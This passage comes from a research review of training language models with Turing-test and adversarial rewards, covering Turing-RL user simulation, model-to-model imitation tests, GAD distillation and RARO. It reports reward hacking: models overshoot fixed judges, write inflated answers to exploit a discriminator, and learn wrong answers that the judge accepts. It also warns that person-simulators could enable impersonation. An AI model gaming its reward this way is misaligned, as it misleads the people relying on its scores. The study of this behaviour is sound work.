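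*Aligning Autoresearch*, by Li and colleagues, instead replaces the discriminator with written criteria and uses no separate check of correctness. One language model drafts criteria for judging a text, and another revises the drafting instructions until expert human writing scores higher than the writing of the model being trained. That model then trains on the criteria, and the process can repeat. Unlike VARL's discriminator, the criteria can be read by people. For sections of scientific papers, the learned criteria favoured a clear focus and careful selection of detail, while the original ones had rewarded sections that tried to summarise the whole paper.

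This training raised a 27-billion-parameter model's lowest score across three sets of criteria from 8.1 to 9.6, on a scale where human writing scores 10. The model scored 11.3 on the first set, which it had trained on. VARL's ideal discriminator would stop favouring a quality once the model showed it as often as people do, but a fixed criterion can keep rewarding more of it. The model may then write better than the experts or only exaggerate what the criteria reward, and the scores cannot distinguish the two. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's paper sections to the original model's by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. This is some evidence of real improvement, but the comparisons were few, the judges had designed the method, and they compared the trained model with the original model rather than with a human writer.

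## Turing-test rewards for language models

VARL combines its discriminator with an automatic check for correctness, but many tasks have no such check. For example, nobody can write a program that decides whether a message is what a certain person would have said next. Several recent methods therefore drop the check and reward a model only for being hard to distinguish from its target. The idea comes from Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its written replies from a person's.

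### Replying as one particular person

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (June 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained language models to play the user in a conversation instead of the assistant. Such a simulator could help developers test assistants, or help social scientists study how people behave. In their method, Turing-RL, the model reads some of one user's past conversations, a short description of the user that another model wrote from them, and the current conversation. It then writes its reasoning, followed by the user's next message.

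The judge is a much larger language model. It reads the user's history and two messages in random order, the real one and the model's, and rates which of them the user wrote. After conversion to a standard order, a score s of 1 means that the judge is confident in the real message, 7 means that it is confident in the model's, and 4 favours neither. The reward is

( min(s, 5) − 1 ) / 6.

A score of 1 gives a reward of 0, a score of 4 gives 0.5, and scores of 5, 6 and 7 all give 0.67. Wang and colleagues added the cap because models in early experiments learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. The cap only partly removes this incentive, because a 5 still gives a higher reward than a 4. The reward is therefore highest when the judge rates the model's messages as at least slightly more human than the user's own. A separate penalty discourages messages much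 longer or shorter than the real one.

They compared this reward with two that try to match the message the user really sent. The first has a judge score how well the model's message covers the content of the real one. The second rewards reasoning that makes the real message more probable. Both can penalise good guesses. For instance, after an answer about English football, a user could easily ask about either the best coach or the best team, but a model that guesses the question the user didn't ask gets a low score.

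All the variants started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on real messages. Wang and colleagues tested them on chat messages and Reddit comments. The chat messages came from a dataset of conversations with AI assistants, whose participants were from 75 countries. For Reddit, they trained on comments from 12 forums and tested on two others. No user appeared in both the training and test data.

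### What the judges could tell

A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made the final comparisons. It rated Turing-RL's messages the most human-like in both domains, by a wide margin in chat. The similarity reward barely improved on fine-tuning by this measure. Turing-RL's messages covered the content of the real ones about as well as those of the model trained to do so. GPT-5, with no special training for the role, did little better than the small model did before training, because it wrote long, hedged messages that sounded like an assistant's.

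These ratings used much the same criteria as the training reward, so a model that had learned to exploit the criteria would also score well. In a more informative test, 360 people read a user's history and chose which of two messages the user had written. The table shows how often they chose the model's message, with 95% margins of error.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% ± 6 | 41% ± 5 |
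| Similarity reward | 50% ± 6 | 52% ± 5 |
| Turing-RL | 57% ± 5 | 50% ± 5 |

On Reddit, the similarity reward worked just as well as Turing-RL. In chat, people already could not tell the fine-tuned model's messages from a person's, so indistinguishability could not improve further. People chose Turing-RL's messages as the human ones 57% of the time, whereas they would choose a perfect copy half the time, as at the equilibrium of the adversarial game. A judge who knew this could identify the imitation 57% of the time by picking the message that seemed less human. One would expect this overshoot from a reward that is higher for a 5 than for a 4.

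Differences may remain even when a result is near 50%. People spent about a minute on each judgement, and in most conditions Sonnet identified the real user at least as accurately as a majority vote of about six people. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may learn to exploit its judge's blind spots, and that a good simulator of a specific person could be used for impersonation and fraud.

The reward depends only on the message, not on the reasoning behind it. The reasoning used in fine-tuning came from a language model that saw the real message and made up an explanation for it. Wang and colleagues note that whether the trained model reasons as its user does is an open question.

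### Passing as a stronger model

Both the target and the judge in a Turing test can be models. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, May 2026) defines a version for any two models. Model B questions an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or a model A instructed to imitate B. A passes if B correctly identifies its partner with a probability of at most ½ + ε, where ε is a small allowance. In a variant, a third model acts as the judge.

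In 2,160 such conversations among nine models, the overall ranking broadly agreed with public leaderboards, but good imitators were not always good judges. GPT-5.4 fooled its judges 91% of the time but judged correctly only 55% of the time. Results also depended heavily on the quality of the judge. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude's accuracy as a judge rose from 40% with one question to 90% with three or more. Ministral 8B, a much weaker judge, was nearly always wrong about Gemini however many questions it asked.

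Mitropolsky and colleagues left open whether the test could serve as a training objective. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) tried this with a simplified test of one question and one answer. The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and the teacher was the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each question the student wrote four answers, and the teacher read each one and said whether it had written it. The reward was

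ln p,

where p is the probability the teacher gave to "yes". The teacher did not change during training and wrote no answers of its own. The student never saw a correct answer or a verdict on correctness.

Training used 1,000 questions in each of four domains, with three runs per domain. The student's accuracy on new questions rose by 12.4 percentage points in commonsense reasoning, 13.0 in school mathematics, 5.4 in programming and 11.9 in writing database queries. The table compares these results with those of three methods that do use correct answers or judgements of correctness.

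| Domain | Before training | Passing as the teacher | Teacher judges correctness | Fine-tuning on teacher's answers | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 57.9% | 70.3% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% |
| School mathematics | 55.7% | 68.8% | 68.9% | 68.6% | 71.9% |
| Programming | 38.8% | 44.3% | 45.7% | 41.6% | 47.0% |
| Database queries | 47.9% | 59.8% | 40.6% | 61.6% | 59.0% |

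The 40.6% average is misleading because one of the three runs scored zero after the student wrapped its queries in text that the test program rejected. The other two runs scored 61.5% and 60.3%.

The student here imitates a machine, and the reward doesn't favour answers that a person would have given or could follow. If the teacher had worked in a way no person could imitate, the student would have been rewarded for doing the same. The experiment is evidence about how much a model can learn from a reward for indistinguishability, but it doesn't test whether the model becomes human-like.

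### Why the student's answers became more accurate

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes than a weaker one, so a mistake is evidence that the weaker one wrote the answer. The teacher solves 96.3% of the mathematics problems and the untrained student 55.7%. If an ideal judge could see only whether an answer was correct, then by the formula p/(p + q) from the adversarial game, it would give a correct answer a 63% chance of being the teacher's and an incorrect one only 8%. In commonsense reasoning, the two models are closer in ability, with the teacher right 83.7% of the time and the student 57.9%, so correctness is weaker evidence and the chances would be 59% and 28%.

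The real teacher behaved in a broadly similar way. Among questions the student had answered both correctly and incorrectly, the correct answers earned a higher average reward on 71% of questions in commonsense reasoning, 78% in programming, 83% in mathematics and 89% in database queries.

To test whether the teacher responded to correctness or only to style, the researchers altered 100 of the student's correct answers in each domain in two ways. One version introduced a mistake with the smallest possible edit, such as turning a plus into a minus. The other added a short heading and left the answer correct. The mistake typically reduced p by a factor of 3.5 in commonsense reasoning, 12 in mathematics, 17 in programming and 72 in database queries. The heading raised or lowered p by a factor of about 2 in every domain.

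This control has two weaknesses. In commonsense reasoning and mathematics, the researchers changed only the final answer, so it no longer followed from the working above it, and the teacher may have been responding to that contradiction rather than to the wrong answer. The test of formatting was also narrow because it used only one fixed heading. A second analysis controlled for 22 surface features, including length, layout and overlap with the question. Correctness was still associated with higher reward, though only weakly in commonsense reasoning (a correlation of 0.16).

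On programming tasks, the reward also helped distinguish better failed attempts from worse ones. When all four of the student's programs failed, a program that passed more of the individual tests earned a higher reward than one that passed fewer in 61.8% of comparisons. An automatic check gives all four programs zero, so the student learns nothing from them. With the check as the reward, all four answers received equal rewards in between 74% and 93% of all groups, compared with about 1% when the student was trying to pass as the teacher.

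*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* gives this as the reason its method beat the automatic check in two domains. The argument is weaker than it looks because the evidence on partial correctness comes from programming, where the check did better. The method's leads in the other two domains are also only 1.3 and 0.8 points, well within the variation between runs. In commonsense reasoning, two of the three runs with the check had collapsed into giving a letter with no explanation.

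The authorship question may mostly be an indirect way of asking whether an answer is correct. The researchers also asked the same teacher whether each answer was correct, and its replies ranked the answers much as its claims of authorship had. The rank correlation was about 0.6 in commonsense reasoning and mathematics and above 0.8 in the other two domains. Training on the correctness question gave almost the same accuracy, excluding the run that scored zero. For tasks where a strong model can judge correctness, the Turing test therefore has no clear advantage over asking the model directly.

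### When the judge is poor

Before training, the teacher recognised only 34.7% of its own answers in commonsense reasoning. A student that copied it perfectly would therefore pass only about a third of the time, which limits what the pass rate can show. During training, the student's pass rate rose from 17.6% to 22.3%, the smallest rise of the four domains.

Yet accuracy rose by 12.4 points, because the training algorithm only compares answers to the same question. A judge can rank those answers well even if it rarely classifies any as its own. This judge classified 15.7% of the student's answers as its own, less than half the rate for answers it had written. In a random pair with one answer from each model, it gave its own answer the higher probability 82% of the time, the best ranking in any of the four domains. Its poor recognition made the pass rate a bad measure of progress, but the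 reward was still useful for training.

A judge that says yes to almost everything did more damage. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini as the teacher. It does not reveal its probabilities, so they asked it about each answer ten times and used

ln( (m + 1) / 12 ),

where m is the number of times it claimed the answer. In three domains the student's accuracy rose, by between 6.9 and 15.6 points. In mathematics, GPT-5 Mini already claimed 85% of the student's answers at the start. Going from 8.5 claims out of ten to ten adds only 0.15 to the reward, while going from none to ten adds 2.4, so there was little left to learn. Accuracy fell from 55.7% to 33.1%. Part of this fall comes from the student's drift towards a notation that the test program does not accept, and there was only one run in each domain, but the judge did nothing to stop the drift.

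Even with the better teacher, reward could rise while accuracy fell. The student saw every question twice, and its average pass rate was higher the second time in all twelve runs, but its accuracy was higher in ten and lower in two. For database queries, the teacher's probability of claiming an *incorrect* answer rose from under 40% to nearly 50%, so the student was also getting better at producing wrong answers that the teacher would claim.

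### What a fixed judge rewards

The judges in both experiments stayed the same throughout training, so the imitator was maximising a fixed reward, with no equilibrium at which it would match its target. Suppose the programmer edits the test 10% of the time and the imitator starts out doing so half the time. The discriminator learns to treat repairing the code as a sign of the programmer. If it then stops learning, the imitator's best response is to repair the code every time. If it kept learning, it would come to treat test edits as a sign of the programmer, which would push the imitator back towards 10%.

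Overshooting is welcome in this case, and can be in mathematics too. If a student solved every problem, making it more accurate than its teacher, a fixed judge would be unlikely to penalise it, whereas a learning judge could eventually use perfect accuracy to identify the student. But a fixed judge encourages overshooting on every feature it associates with the target, including ones where more is not better. If the target's answers were longer than the imitator's when the judge was trained, the imitator may learn to write ever longer answers.

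Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They wanted a small model to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its answers, because they could not see its probabilities. When they kept the discriminator fixed, the small model began to exploit it after about 300 training steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. GPT-5-Chat's answers to the main set of test questions averaged 329 tokens.

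### Judges that keep learning

Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains the discriminator alongside the student. The discriminator gives each answer a score D and learns by lowering

−ln σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This loss is small when the teacher's answer scores well above the student's. The student's reward is the score of its own answer. Before the game begins, the student trains for one pass on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. Without this preparation, one side started too far ahead and the results were worse.

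Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. GPT-4o scored the teacher's answers at 51.7. It scored a 14-billion-parameter student's answers at 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and 52.1 after GAD. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers to those of the fine-tuned students in most comparisons. The fine-tuned student reused more of the teacher's phrases but scored lower. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that it had copied the teacher's wording, while the student trained with GAD had learned the general style.

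However, the student remained distinguishable from the teacher. Its answers averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 after, a third longer than the teacher's. A discriminator that only counted tokens could have exploited this difference. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, so the extra length may also help explain why the student outscored the model it was imitating.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out that once the imitator is as good as the expert, a learning judge that sees one answer at a time and must name its source can only guess. The imitator's reward is then random. Of four equally good answers, two might earn 1 and two might earn 0, and training would push the model towards the first two for no reason.

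The RARO method shows the critic an expert's answer and the model's answer together and lets it declare a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and a smaller reward for a tie. The model gets 1 when the critic mistakenly picks its answer, and some reward for a tie. If a tie gives the critic 0.6, its best strategy is to declare one unless it gives one of the answers more than a 60% chance of being the expert's. If the model produces four answers that all match the expert's, each one ties and gets the same reward, so training does not change the model.

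In RARO, one language model acts as both answerer and critic, and it reasons before each answer or verdict. The demonstrations contain only questions and answers, so the model must learn for itself how to reason towards answers like the expert's. Compared with the best other method without an automatic check, RARO raised accuracy by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2 points on general mathematics. On the puzzle, it nearly matched training with an automatic check. In mathematics, the critic's task is much easier because one of the two answers it compares is always the expert's. Poetry is closer to the tasks the method is meant for, and RARO's win rate against the expert poems was 19.1 points higher than that of the other methods. GPT-5 judged the poems, so it is unknown whether human readers would agree.

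The critic compares only the answers, not the reasoning that led to them. If people wrote the demonstrations, RARO would favour model answers that resemble theirs, even if the model's reasoning was strange.

Judges that learn during training can also forget what they learned earlier, so RARO's critic and VARL's discriminator train on answers from all stages of training. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses the same issue in GAD. It shows that the reward depends on which of the student's answers the discriminator trains against, and uses persistent comparisons to make the reward more stable.

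The learning judges in these experiments were also small. GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student, and when Ye and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. RARO's critic is the same model as the one it judges. Turing-RL's judge has about fifty times as many parameters as the model it trains, so it can detect subtler differences at the outset, but because it is fixed, it cannot adapt to what the model learns later. In chat, a judge that kept training could have learned that the more human-looking message was usually the imitation.
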